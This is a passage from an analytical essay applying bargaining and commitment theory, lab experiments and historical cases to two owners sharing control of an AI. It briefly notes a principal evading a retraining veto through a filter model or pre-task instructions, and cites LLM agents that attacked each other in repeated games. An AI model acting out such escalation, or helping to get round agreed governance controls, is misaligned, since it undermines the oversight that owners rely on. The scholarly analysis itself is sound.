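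Even if the present leaders mean well, their successors may not keep an agreement. Chadefaux points out that a later leader might value weapons for their own sake and abandon a schedule of reductions. Patell and Guest call the same worry the *type shift problem*. A signal that would be convincing if a country's aims were fixed may fail to convince because officials change, or because power changes what they want. If A agrees to hand over a tenth of its chips each year for five years, B has to consider who will be governing A in year three, so B should want the most important transfers to come first.

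### A veto or a share of the output

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* makes a similar argument about domestic politics. In it, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote, which they could expect to lead to higher taxes, because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it by promising to share their wealth. The poor could threaten revolution only at certain times, and once the danger had passed, the elites would have no reason to keep paying. With the vote, the poor could set taxes themselves even when they couldn't threaten revolution.

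Surprisingly, the argument implies that the elite has to give up power if the threat of revolution is rare, but can keep it if the threat is frequent. When threats are frequent, the elite can buy off the poor each time, because the poor know that the next threat will bring another payment. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why the elite in Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of giving up power.

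The same reasoning applies when an owner of a shared AI has leverage only some of the time. Suppose B can disrupt the AI only during major upgrades, when A needs B's staff, and that a breakdown then would be worth 3 to B and leave A with nothing. A can give B at most 40% of a period's output, and B gets 10% in periods when it poses no threat. At δ = 0.9, if upgrades come in 20% of periods, receiving 40% during each upgrade and 10% otherwise is worth only 1.84 to B, so B prefers a breakdown. If upgrades come in 80% of periods, the same shares are worth 3.46 and B accepts them. The break-even frequency is about 63%.

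Below that point, A needs to give B something that lasts. A veto that secured B 40% of the output in every period would be worth 4 to B. A might instead offer to pay B this time and grant the veto at the next upgrade. If B believed this, it would value the deal at about 3.23 and agree. But A could repeat the offer at every upgrade, and B would then be back to 1.84. B should therefore insist on getting the veto while it can still disrupt the upgrade.

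In the retraining example, keeping a veto is worth about six times as much to B as the promise of a larger share. Suppose A offers B 40% of the output forever in exchange for the right to retrain the AI alone. B gets 0.4 in the first period and nothing after that, because A can demand everything once it has the right. If B keeps its veto, it can secure only 25% of the output, but it can defend that share in every period, for a total of 2.5.

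*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same weakness in a possible agreement between the United States and China. Before either has superintelligence, both might gladly agree that the winner of the race will share the benefits, since a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is better than a 20% chance of having all of them. Once the race is won, the winner would have no incentive to share.

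A side can accept a promise of output instead of a share of control if something can enforce the promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, works through a simple version of the franchise model with and without binding agreements. When agreements are binding, the elite never extends the vote. It keeps power but agrees not to tax the poor in return for an agreed payment, and both sides do better than they would without the agreement. Two companies may therefore not need vetoes over each other if a court can enforce their contracts, but two nuclear powers probably do because no court can enforce theirs.

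The evidence for the franchise argument is disputed. According to the Academy, Haggard and Kaufman examined around 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found the kind of conflict the theory describes in more than half of them. Treisman judged that only a third of a larger set of cases fitted a deliberate choice to democratize, though the Academy objects to how he classified them. On the British case, Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey that they used to link the Reform Act of 1832 to the threat of rebellion.

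Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to their paper's proposition about frequent and rare threats, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The general point about promises seems more reliable than any exact threshold, because it assumes only that one side will be weaker later and that nobody can enforce the promise.

A partial transfer of power may not work as a commitment. In the original model, giving the vote to some of the poor achieves nothing unless it makes the poor a majority. Similarly, if changing the AI's goals takes two-thirds of the votes, raising B's share from 20% to 30% doesn't let B block a change, but raising it to 34% does. A could present the smaller transfer as a generous concession even though it would leave B no safer.

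The paper also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Later work by Acemoglu and Robinson shows that even where this is true, a group that loses formal power has a reason to invest in other kinds. After the American Civil War, landowners in the South kept much of the old plantation economy through intimidation, restrictions on workers' movement and the removal of voting rights. A principal that grants a veto over retraining has a similar incentive to get around it. It might train a separate model to filter the shared AI's answers, or write the instructions that the AI reads before each task, neither of which would count as retraining.

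## What experiments and history show

According to the commitment models, B fights because A can't bind itself to treat B well later, and A's growing strength alone wouldn't make B fight. We can test this only by changing A's ability to make binding promises while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but it never happens in historical cases.

### Turning the commitment problem on and off

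In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing divide 10 tokens and then another 10. Player A made both offers, and only player B could start a fight. A fight cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20, whatever the two had agreed before. B had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

Fighting at once is worth 16 − 5 = 11 to B. A fight in the second stage is worth only 6 − 5 = 1, so once B has accepted a good first offer, A can safely offer nothing in the second stage. B can therefore count on at most the first 10 tokens from peace, which is less than the 11 from fighting at once, so B should always fight.

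In another version, a computer automatically carried out the second offer that A had announced at the start. The odds and costs were the same, but A could now promise B a total of 11 and B could rely on it. B fought in the first stage in 56.6% of rounds without the binding promise and in 44.3% with it.

Binding promises clearly reduced fighting, but by less than the theory predicts, which is a drop from 100% to 0%. Part of the remaining conflict came from A's low offers. A promised fewer than 11 tokens in 42% of rounds with binding promises, and B then fought about 60% of the time. When A promised 11 or more, B still fought 32% of the time.

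Surprisingly, A gained nothing from being able to make binding promises. A averaged 3.7 tokens without them and 3.6 with them, while B's average rose from 10.2 to 11.8, partly because A sometimes promised more than it needed to. An owner of a shared AI might reasonably ask who would benefit before agreeing to make binding promises.

The experiment had seven versions and 470 participants in all. Each version changed one feature of the baseline.

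| Version | Value to B of fighting at once | Prediction | How often B fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | Always fight | 56.6% |
| A's second offer is binding | 11 | Never fight | 44.3% |
| B's first-stage odds are 70% | 9 | Never fight | 41.0% |
| Players chat before each round | 11 | Always fight | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | Always fight | 37.4% |
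| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Never fight | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | Always fight | 71.8% |

B fought less often after two minutes of chat than when A could make a binding promise, even though nothing said in the chat was binding. This is odd because A could already announce its planned second offer in the baseline, and doing so had no measurable effect. B was right to ignore the announcement, because A offered less than half a token on average when the game reached the second stage.

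The chat seems to have helped players agree on an even split, either as ten tokens now and none later or as five in each stage. A first offer of five led to a fight 66% of the time in the baseline but 31% after a chat.

An even split gives B 10 tokens, only one less than B would get from a fight on average, and many players may have preferred the safer and fairer outcome. When fighting cost only 1 token and was worth 15 to B, B fought 65% of the time even if A offered all 10 tokens in the first stage. When fighting cost 9 tokens, B fought 8% of the time after the same offer. Fairness may therefore help prevent a fight when B would gain little from one, but it would probably do little to protect a shared AI that one owner could seize with little loss.

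### The weight of the future

In the models, patience makes B more willing to fight a rising A. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) by varying the chance that a game would continue. In each period, A offered B part of a new sum worth 1. If B refused, each player paid 0.2, and a lottery decided who would get everything from then on. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards, as in the two-round example. The game continued after each period with probability δ, which was 0.3 for one group of 36 people and 0.7 for another.

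Fearon showed in 1995 that B fights in this game if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is B's cost of fighting. At δ = 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is about 0.02, so B should refuse every first offer. At δ = 0.3, the left side is negative, so B should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

Each participant played everyone else in their session in one cycle, then again in a second. In the second cycle, B refused 63% of first offers when δ was 0.7 and 51% when it was 0.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve, so the evidence is fairly weak. But the comparison includes many low offers that B had reason to refuse at either value of δ. The difference is much clearer among offers of at least 0.7, where B refused 61% when δ was 0.7 and 35% when it was 0.3.

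In the first cycle, B had refused only 43% and 24% of these higher offers. Practice therefore made B more willing to fight, particularly when the game was likely to continue. The owners of a shared AI would presumably have experienced negotiators and good advice, so they may behave more as the model predicts than students new to the game did. This could mean more breakdowns for a declining owner.

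Tingley varied only the likelihood of future bargaining. In the model, this has the same effect as varying how much people care about later income, but real people may respond to the two differently.

The sum to be divided was also the same in every period, whereas the output of a shared AI would probably grow. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) studied growing and shrinking sums. Over 21 periods, player A's relative strength rose from 20% to 80% and player B's fell by the same amount. The players split each period's sum evenly unless one of them challenged. A challenge reduced the sum and divided the rest according to relative strength. Challenges were most common when the sum shrank from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 and least common when it grew from 10,000 to 30,000, although standard theory predicts the same pattern of challenges in both cases.

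This encouraging result may not carry over to AI, because a challenge in that game decided only one period's division. If a fight decides who controls the AI permanently, growth raises the value of winning. In the two-round example, B expects 120 from fighting and at most 110 from peace. If the second year's output doubles to 200, B expects 190 from fighting and at most 140 from peace, so the gap widens from 10 to 50.

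In all of these experiments, the odds change on a fixed schedule whatever the players agree. They therefore leave out the feature of a shared AI that matters most here, which is that each side's share changes its future bargaining power. Jiang and colleagues knew of only three earlier experiments on power that shifts over time. There appears to be no published experiment in which the share a player wins changes its odds in a later fight.

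Abbink and colleagues propose an experiment in which each player's share affects its future bargaining power, and they expect more fighting than when the shift in power is fixed. Fearon's model suggests less fighting, as long as the odds of winning change smoothly with the shares, because one side can reduce its demand until the other accepts. An experiment could test this by setting a player's chance of winning the next fight equal to its share, and comparing the results with a version in which the odds jump when a share passes one half.

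Principals might also leave some of their bargaining to AI agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Each player's best outcome came from attacking a passive opponent, but peace was better for both than attacking each other. War broke out in 65% of ordinary two-player games, in 42.5% when the players could exchange public messages, and in 81% with three players.

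When the AI agents played games with a known length of ten periods, every game ended in war. A player gains nothing later by holding back in the last period, and reasoning backwards from there gives each player a reason to attack from the start. Power didn't shift in these games, and the agents couldn't offer each other anything, so the results don't test the bargaining models directly. But they are a reason to be careful about using AI negotiators for an agreement with a fixed end date, such as the interim treaty that Forethought proposes.

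### Navies, coal and steel

The stakes in historical cases are larger than in experiments played for tokens, but the causes are much harder to isolate. If Chadefaux is right, we should find rising powers giving up some of their future strength to reassure their rivals.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 looks like an example. After the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and had announced plans for a fleet "second to none". Britain could therefore expect its bargaining position to weaken before long. The United States then called a conference at which five countries agreed to limit their navies. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

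The two countries might have signed the same treaty to save money, even if neither expected a war. Chadefaux gives this explanation for the naval restraint between Britain and Germany from 1912 to 1914, since Britain had made clear it would match whatever Germany built.

There is some evidence of real fear before the 1922 treaty. In 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, compared relations between the United States and Britain to those between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The treaty's limits on ships evidently did not end this fear entirely, since in 1927 the head of the British Foreign Office's American department still refused to call a war with America "unthinkable".

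Later events don't show which of these explanations is right either. Britain and the United States stayed at peace, but Japan, which had also signed, was at war with the United States by the end of 1941.

The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by the Treaty of Paris in 1951, regulated industries that military power depended on. France had reason to fear Germany's recovery, and earlier arms agreements had failed to prevent Germany's rise. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the community to make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The treaty put both countries' coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could monitor production and fine violators.

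Germany could keep growing richer, which fits the idea of limiting power separately from benefits. The High Authority had no force to stop a country that ignored it, but Chadefaux argues that monitoring would at least give the other countries early warning.

The members also had ordinary economic aims. The Community was a trading zone and in some ways a cartel, and a cartel in coal and steel could have attracted them even if they had not feared war. Chadefaux replies that the founders chose two industries central to war instead of, say, agriculture, and that Schuman addressed his proposal to France and Germany. This makes a security motive likely, but it doesn't show that the Community kept the peace. Germany in 1951 was divided and had foreign troops on its soil, so it could hardly have started a war with France even without the Community.

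Rivals may also settle their differences by taking from a third party. After Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769, Austria feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Part of the solution was to compensate Austria with land from Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned in 1772. Two large owners of an AI could similarly restore the balance between them by dividing a small owner's share.

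### Munich and the Golan Heights

For stakes that give their holder power, Fearon's model predicts small, peaceful concessions unless a single one would change the odds sharply.

At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region that contained many of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. Germany occupied most of the rest of the country in March 1939, and Britain and France went to war in September, after Germany invaded Poland. The Sudetenland was clearly a stake that strengthened its new holder. But the timing fits the model poorly, since under the model Britain and France would have fought before giving up such an important position. Czechoslovakia, which might have chosen differently, had no say in the agreement, and a two-party model leaves this out.

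Uncertainty about Hitler's aims explains the concession better. Soon after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, a senior British official, was unsure whether this was the first step in an eastward expansion. Britain and France could hope that a large enough concession would satisfy Hitler. By late August 1939 Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had much less doubt, and wrote that if Hitler wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

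Powell concludes that Britain was at first unsure of Hitler's aims, and then found that it would rather fight than satisfy them. Another possibility is that Germany misjudged Britain, which had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. Powell accepts that this could fit the events of 1939 but finds it hard to reconcile with Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940, when Germany could have had little doubt that Britain would fight.

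The Golan Heights are a better example of a sudden change in the odds, because high ground gives its holder a clear military advantage. Israel took them from Syria in the 1967 Six-Day War, without a series of small concessions beforehand. The two countries had tried to limit each other's power through demilitarized zones created after Israel's independence in 1948, but these did not prevent the war.

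But the 1967 war had several fronts and many causes, so we can't infer that the two sides fought because they couldn't bargain over the Golan Heights. National feeling and control of water also help explain why neither side would want to give up the Heights. The case is a good example of a stake that carries military advantage, but it is weak evidence of how such a stake affects bargaining.

### Why the visible cases mislead

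We also can't learn from famous cases how often shifts in power lead to war. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if both are right, we would still need to know how many similar shifts passed without attracting attention.

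Statistical studies can include quieter cases, but they have to measure what leaders expected, because a declining side acts on the power it thinks its rival will have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. They found that when one state's expected chance rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it, which supports the bargaining models' central prediction with evidence from real states.

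*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) shows theoretically that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than likely but moderate ones. It also reports that higher interest on government debt made war between major powers more likely from 1816 to 1992. This would make sense if rising states sometimes borrow to compensate declining ones immediately.

Even a large dataset may omit successful bargains. A state that expects a new fleet to provoke an attack may never build it, and then there is no shift in power to record. War followed in 12 of Allison's 16 cases, or 75%. If there were also 84 unrecorded cases in which the rising side held back, the rate would be only 12%.

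The same caution can make shifts in power look safer than they are. A state is more likely to go ahead with a shift it thinks its rival will tolerate, so the shifts we observe may be unusually harmless. The experiments avoid both problems because the experimenter, rather than the players, chooses the shift.

Chadefaux responds to the objection that hardly any wars begin with one side attacking because it expects to be attacked. He suggests this may be a selection effect, in which such wars are rare because states negotiate before the situation becomes that dangerous. This is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if both visible bargains and their absence count as support. Better evidence would be records of plans that a government dropped because it feared a rival's reaction. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul kept France's fleet at two-thirds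 the size of Britain's to avoid a preventive attack.

Selection effects could also mislead the designers of a shared AI. If no owner in an existing project has ever fought over the right to retrain a model, the right may be harmless, or earlier owners may never have dared to ask for it.

### What could carry over to a shared AI

The findings about commitment seem the most likely to apply to AI, because the experiments didn't involve territory or armies. Players fought more when an opponent was about to become stronger and couldn't make a binding promise, and two companies could be in the same position. Companies can often enforce contracts in court, so they resemble the players who could make binding promises more than states do. But those players still fought in 44% of rounds, so a contract also needs terms that the declining side would accept.

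The benefits of repeated dealing probably carry over less well to a shared AI. Players who kept the same partner for 20 rounds fought less, but a fight ended only one round and the next began with the original odds, so B could fight once to teach A a lesson. An owner that loses control of an AI may never get another round. The experiments also used small sums, and as Abbink and colleagues point out, losing a few yuan is very different from losing millions of lives.

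The naval treaty covered warships, which were expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, and whose crews needed long training. Data centers have some of these properties, so owners could plausibly limit or monitor them as the High Authority monitored steel. But early warning helps only if the other owners can respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. That was a reasonable hope when rearming took years, but less so if an owner can copy a model in an afternoon.

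The lessons of Munich and the Golan Heights depend most on territory, because a model can be copied and a hill can't.

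## Agreements that shift influence toward the better predictor

A and B could agree at the start on a rule that adjusts their influence shares as events unfold, instead of renegotiating every year. One such rule, which has a strong mathematical argument in its favor, gives a principal more influence when its predictions turn out better than the other's. When they sign, both principals can expect to gain from this rule. But it moves power from one side to the other, and the argument for it assumes that neither side can leave.

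### Fixed weights when the principals agree about the facts

The argument starts from a theorem in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem was meant to show how a society should weigh its members' interests, but it also applies to an AI that acts for two principals, A and B. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) states it formally. Suppose that A, B and the AI all rank risky options by expected utility. Suppose also that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever both principals are, and prefers one whenever one principal prefers it and the other doesn't prefer the alternative. Then the AI must maximize w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B, where the weights are positive and fixed.

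Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the addition with an example about fruit, adapted here. Suppose A wants a hospital, B wants a railway, and neither cares about the other's project. Under one plan, the AI tosses a coin and builds both projects on heads and neither on tails. Under another, it builds only the hospital on heads and only the railway on tails. Each principal has a 50% chance of getting its project under either plan, so both are indifferent between the plans, and the AI must be too. To the AI, the value of building both plus the value of building neither therefore equals the value of the hospital alone plus the value of the railway alone. If building neither has zero value, the value of both projects is the sum of their separate values.

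The theorem doesn't determine which weights A and B should choose. As Critch points out, a policy that serves only A can't be made better for B without making A worse off, but B would never agree to it.

The coin example also depends on both principals thinking the coin is fair. If B thought heads was more likely, it would prefer the first plan, since that is the one that builds the railway on heads. Mongin and Pivato show how serious this problem is. If the AI must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and must respect every preference the principals share, then two principals with different goals must have identical beliefs. (The proof assumes only that they rank at least one pair of options the same way.)

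### Why the weights have to move

Critch and Russell keep the requirement to respect shared preferences, but let the AI judge A's benefit by A's beliefs and B's benefit by B's. Before the AI starts work, the principals choose the policy that maximizes

w_A·E_A[U_A] + w_B·E_B[U_B]

where E_A and E_B are averages calculated with each side's own probabilities. Suppose the AI will observe something, o, before it acts. Each average is a sum over the possible observations, so each observation contributes

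w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[U_A given o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[U_B given o]

The AI can plan a separate response to each observation, so once it has seen o, it should maximize this expression alone. The weights are now w_A·P_A(o) and w_B·P_B(o), so each principal's original weight is multiplied by the probability that principal gave to what the AI observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same factor, which is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

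In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. They start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and the robot gives her the whole cake, and if it is green, the same happens for Bob. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No pair of fixed weights can give both of them 27.

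Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance in any year that demand for the shared AI's services will grow, and B thinks the chance is 40%. Their weights start equal. If demand grows in the first year, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, so A has 2/3 and B has 1/3. Each further year of growth doubles the ratio, so after three years of growth in total, A has 8/9 and B has 1/9. A year without growth divides the ratio by three, because A gave it a probability of 20% and B gave it 60%.

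Both principals have reason to sign the contract. If their utilities are logarithmic, each one's portion of the output matches its weight. After one year, A expects an average portion of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or 58%, and B also expects 58%. Allowing for the risk, the contract is worth as much as a guaranteed 54.8% to A and 54.2% to B.

Over many years, the rule can leave one side with almost no influence, even when neither side's estimate was right. With these beliefs, A's weight tends towards 1 if demand grows in more than about 61% of years, and towards 0 if it grows in fewer. If demand grows in 65% of years, A's estimate is off by 15 points and B's by 25, and A ends up with nearly all the influence.

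### Sharing has to beat racing

Critch studied these contracts to make joint ownership more attractive than a race between separate systems. He argues that it won't matter whose values a joint system ought to serve unless sharing appeals to both sides. Even a good deal may fail if it is too complicated to negotiate. *New paper* (2017), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, adds that groups already have strong reasons to collaborate, because which group an AI serves matters much less than whether it serves anyone at all. But developers disagree about how likely an AI that serves nobody is, so better terms could still decide whether they share.

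A bet can make sharing look better. Suppose the shared AI earns $100 million a year, but A and B could each make $52 million alone. No fixed division gives both of them that much, but A values the contract above at $54.8 million and B values it at $54.2 million, so they would both join.

However, the bet hasn't produced any money. A and B make $100 million together, and would have made $104 million apart. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) discusses this problem under Mongin's term "spurious unanimity". In its example, a town unanimously supports renovating its pedestrian mall. Half the residents expect crowds of paying tourists, and the other half expect a quieter and more pleasant center. Everybody knows that half the town will be disappointed, so the unanimous vote is a poor argument for the project.

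Blume and colleagues propose judging such deals by the true probabilities, even though nobody knows them. By that test, A and B would both do better with a fixed even split than with their bet if the true chance of first-year growth is between 50% and about 71%. This weakens the case for the contract considerably, though perhaps not when the alternative is an arms race. If two rushed systems would be as dangerous as Critch fears, a joint project may be worth having even if the owners joined it partly by mistake.

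### When the loser stays

Critch and Russell mention in passing that these contracts work "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets have been settled. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) looked at when a principal who had lost the bets might stop being willing. They built a simple agent that moves around a grid on behalf of two principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so one move in five would fail.

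When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes, which multiply the ratio of the weights by about six in the first principal's favor. Until the turn, the second principal would still have expected to do well. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and it knew that it had lost. Neither principal could leave, so the experiment shows when they would be tempted to leave but not what they would do.

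We can work out what B would do with the numbers from the earlier sections. The AI's output is worth 1 a year, δ is 0.9, a fight costs each side 1, and the odds match the shares, so p(x) = x. To keep the sums simple, each side cares only about its expected output. (With logarithmic utilities, both would be more afraid of losing a fight and readier to stay.)

Demand has just grown, and B's share is about to fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If B fights now, at the old odds, it expects 5 − 1 = 4. If it accepts 1/3 forever, it gets only 3.33, so it would rather fight.

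Powell's inefficiency condition doesn't hold here. The amount A can secure by fighting rises from 4 to 5.67, an increase of 1.1 after discounting, which is less than the bargaining surplus of 2. Some peaceful deal is therefore possible, though not on the contract's terms. A could keep B in the agreement by giving it the whole first year's output and then its contractual third, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4.

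Larger surprises are harder to survive. In each row of this table, B expects 4 from fighting.

| How many times likelier A thought the event was | A's new share | B's value under the contract | Most B could get from any peaceful deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 4.0 | 5.5 | B is just willing to keep the contract |
| 2 | 67% | 3.3 | 4.9 | B stays only if A pays extra |
| 3.3 | 77% | 2.3 | 4.0 | B is just willing to stay if it gets the best possible deal |
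| 8 | 89% | 1.1 | 2.9 | Breakdown |

The last row could describe three years of good results that the AI learns about all at once. With linear utilities, even the first year of growth would be too much for B under the contract, because the AI would then give A everything.

These figures assume that B expects no further changes. If B still believes that growth has only a 40% chance, it expects its share to recover to 44% next year on average, and to keep rising after that. Staying is then worth at least 4.3 to B, so it doesn't fight. But if B has decided that A was right, it expects to lose even more and has a stronger reason to leave, so the contract is more stable when B doesn't revise its beliefs.

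B also stays if the AI shifts the weights, and therefore the odds, before B can react. At the new odds, a fight is worth only 2.33 to B, less than B gets from the contract. This won't work if B can read the sales figures before the AI does.

The winner may not keep to the contract either. Once A has 2/3 of the influence, B can't stop it from asking for more, and if A makes all the offers in Fearon's model, it can take another percentage point every year. A might also refuse to give up influence when it loses. If demand fails to grow in the second year, the contract requires A's share to fall from 67% to 40%. Accepting that share permanently would be worth 4 to A, while fighting at the old odds would be worth 5.67.

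### Limiting the bet

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, study a similar problem among traders who have different beliefs and can leave a risk-sharing arrangement to live on their own income. In the best arrangement that nobody wants to leave, the weights shift toward the traders whose beliefs the evidence favors, but stop when another trader is about to leave. They move back if later evidence favors that trader. Every trader therefore keeps some wealth in the long run, whereas with binding contracts only those with correct beliefs do.

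A trader's income outside the arrangement doesn't depend on the weights, so this model is closest to *leaving custody of the AI unchanged*. The weights on the principals' goals move, but the chips, the keys and the right to approve retraining stay where they are. A's odds of winning a fight then remain at 50% however well it predicts, and Powell's condition can't hold because A never becomes stronger. B doesn't become weaker either, so it can still expect 4 years' output from a fight and insist on at least 40% of the output. The principals can't enforce any bet that would leave it with less. If each side lost 1.67 years' output in a fight instead of 1, B would accept a third. It would accept a ninth only if each side lost almost four years' output. Fixed custody also has a practical drawback, because a principal whose forecasts keep failing can still block changes to the AI.

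The principals could also *cap how far the weights move in a year*, say at ten percentage points. If the contract only postpones the rest of the shift, B gets 40% this year and a third every year after. That is worth 3.4 in total, so B still prefers to fight. If the contract cancels the rest of the shift, B keeps 40% and is just willing to stay.

With logarithmic utilities and a single year's bet, a cap that cancels any excess makes the contract worth as much to B as a guaranteed 51.0% share, down from 54.2%. B's share after a year without growth falls from 75% to 60%. The value to A rises slightly, from 54.8% to 55.3%. Together they lose about 30% of what they had expected to gain over an even split, and B bears all of the loss. They might do better by adjusting the other terms to suit the cap. Boonen and Ghossoub's *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints*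 describes how to find efficient contracts between two parties with different beliefs when each side's exposure to risk is limited.

*A guaranteed minimum* protects against a long run of bad luck or bad judgment. After ten consecutive years of growth, the original contract would leave B with 0.1% of the influence, whereas a 20% minimum would stop the decline after the second year. It wouldn't prevent a fight in the first year, because B would rather fight than drop to a third of the influence. A expects the minimum to take away influence it would otherwise have earned, though under the true probabilities it may lose nothing. Blume and colleagues show that if everyone is equally patient, an arrangement that is efficient under the true probabilities never pushes anyone's consumption towards zero unless they started with nothing.

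The principals could honor larger bets if they paid deposits in advance. Karaivanov (2026) models an insurance platform that holds part of a customer's income in escrow, and finds that this makes it easier to keep customers in the scheme and in some cases allows full insurance. For the first year's bet, B would have to deposit 0.67 of a year's output, and A would have to deposit 1.5 years' output because its share could fall to a quarter. Together, the deposits would tie up more than two years of the AI's output, and somebody would have to hold them where neither principal could seize them.

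### Whose beliefs count?

The theorem also assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs and that neither revises its own in response. This is a strong assumption to make about rivals. If B is eager to bet against growth, A should wonder whether B has information that A lacks. Critch suggests that a principal might trade some of its control for the other's information, but leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

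A principal can gain under the rule by misreporting its beliefs, although a reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought the rule would discourage cheating because it rewards a principal for providing a model that predicts well. Suppose B reports its beliefs honestly and A has logarithmic utility. A then does best to report a 69% chance of growth instead of the 80% it believes. This gives up a little if demand grows but protects A if it doesn't, and it raises the contract's value to A from 54.8% to 55.9%. Karaivanov's deposits probably wouldn't help with this, since they don't work in his model when the problem is hidden income.

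Another reviewer doubted that people would want such a contract, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favors the other side. B might well feel this way after three years of growth. A principal that cares about fairness could still accept a small bet, but it would probably also want a guaranteed minimum.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend negotiable reinforcement learning directly. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) instead extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options, an approach that might suit governments that haven't settled what they want from an AI. The first open problem Critch listed in 2017 was ensuring that each party does better under the contract than without an agreement. A contract for a shared AI would have to meet that condition again after every observation, and what each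 party could get without an agreement may have changed by then.

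## Keeping each transfer of control small

B fights when one event would shift the odds by more than the surplus can offset. One remedy is for the agreement to transfer control in steps too small to be worth fighting over. Economists have modeled this kind of gradual exchange between parties who can't enforce promises. Their models support the idea, but also show that small steps have drawbacks and don't always protect the weaker side.

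### Paying in installments

Suppose B's engineers can build software that only A will use, and no court can make A pay for it. If B does all the work first, A can keep the software and pay nothing, so B does no work. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, show that the two can still trade if B works in installments and A pays after each one. B stops if A ever fails to pay, so A pays as long as the next payment is smaller than what it expects to gain from the rest of the work.

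In their numerical example, k units of work cost the seller k and are worth 2√k to the buyer. The ideal amount is 1 unit, which produces a joint gain of 1. After each installment, the relationship has a 10% chance of ending for outside reasons. Their formula gives the following sequence.

| Installment | Work added | Total work | Joint gain if the exchange ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.70 |
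| 2 | 0.114 | 0.316 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.392 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.487 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.601 | 0.95 |
| Limit | | 0.81 | 0.99 |

After the first installment, the buyer has software worth 0.90. If it refuses to pay, it keeps the 0.90 and gets nothing more. If it pays the 0.20 it owes, it is left with 0.70 but can expect another 0.20 from later installments. Both choices are worth 0.90, so the buyer is just willing to pay. The installments have to shrink because the buyer has less future work to lose by refusing each time.

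For a shared AI, the exchange can't have a known last installment. The buyer wouldn't pay for it, so the seller wouldn't supply it, and the same reasoning would then rule out each earlier installment. A fixed cost per installment has the same effect. The tenth installment adds only about 0.005 to the joint gain, so if each one needed an inspection costing more than that, both sides could work out where the exchange would stop, and it would never start. Pitchford and Snyder note that real people often cooperate for a while in games with a known end, so the collapse may be less complete in practice.

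### How large a step can be

The software doesn't help A win a fight with B. When a transfer does strengthen its recipient, the transfer must also meet a condition on its size.

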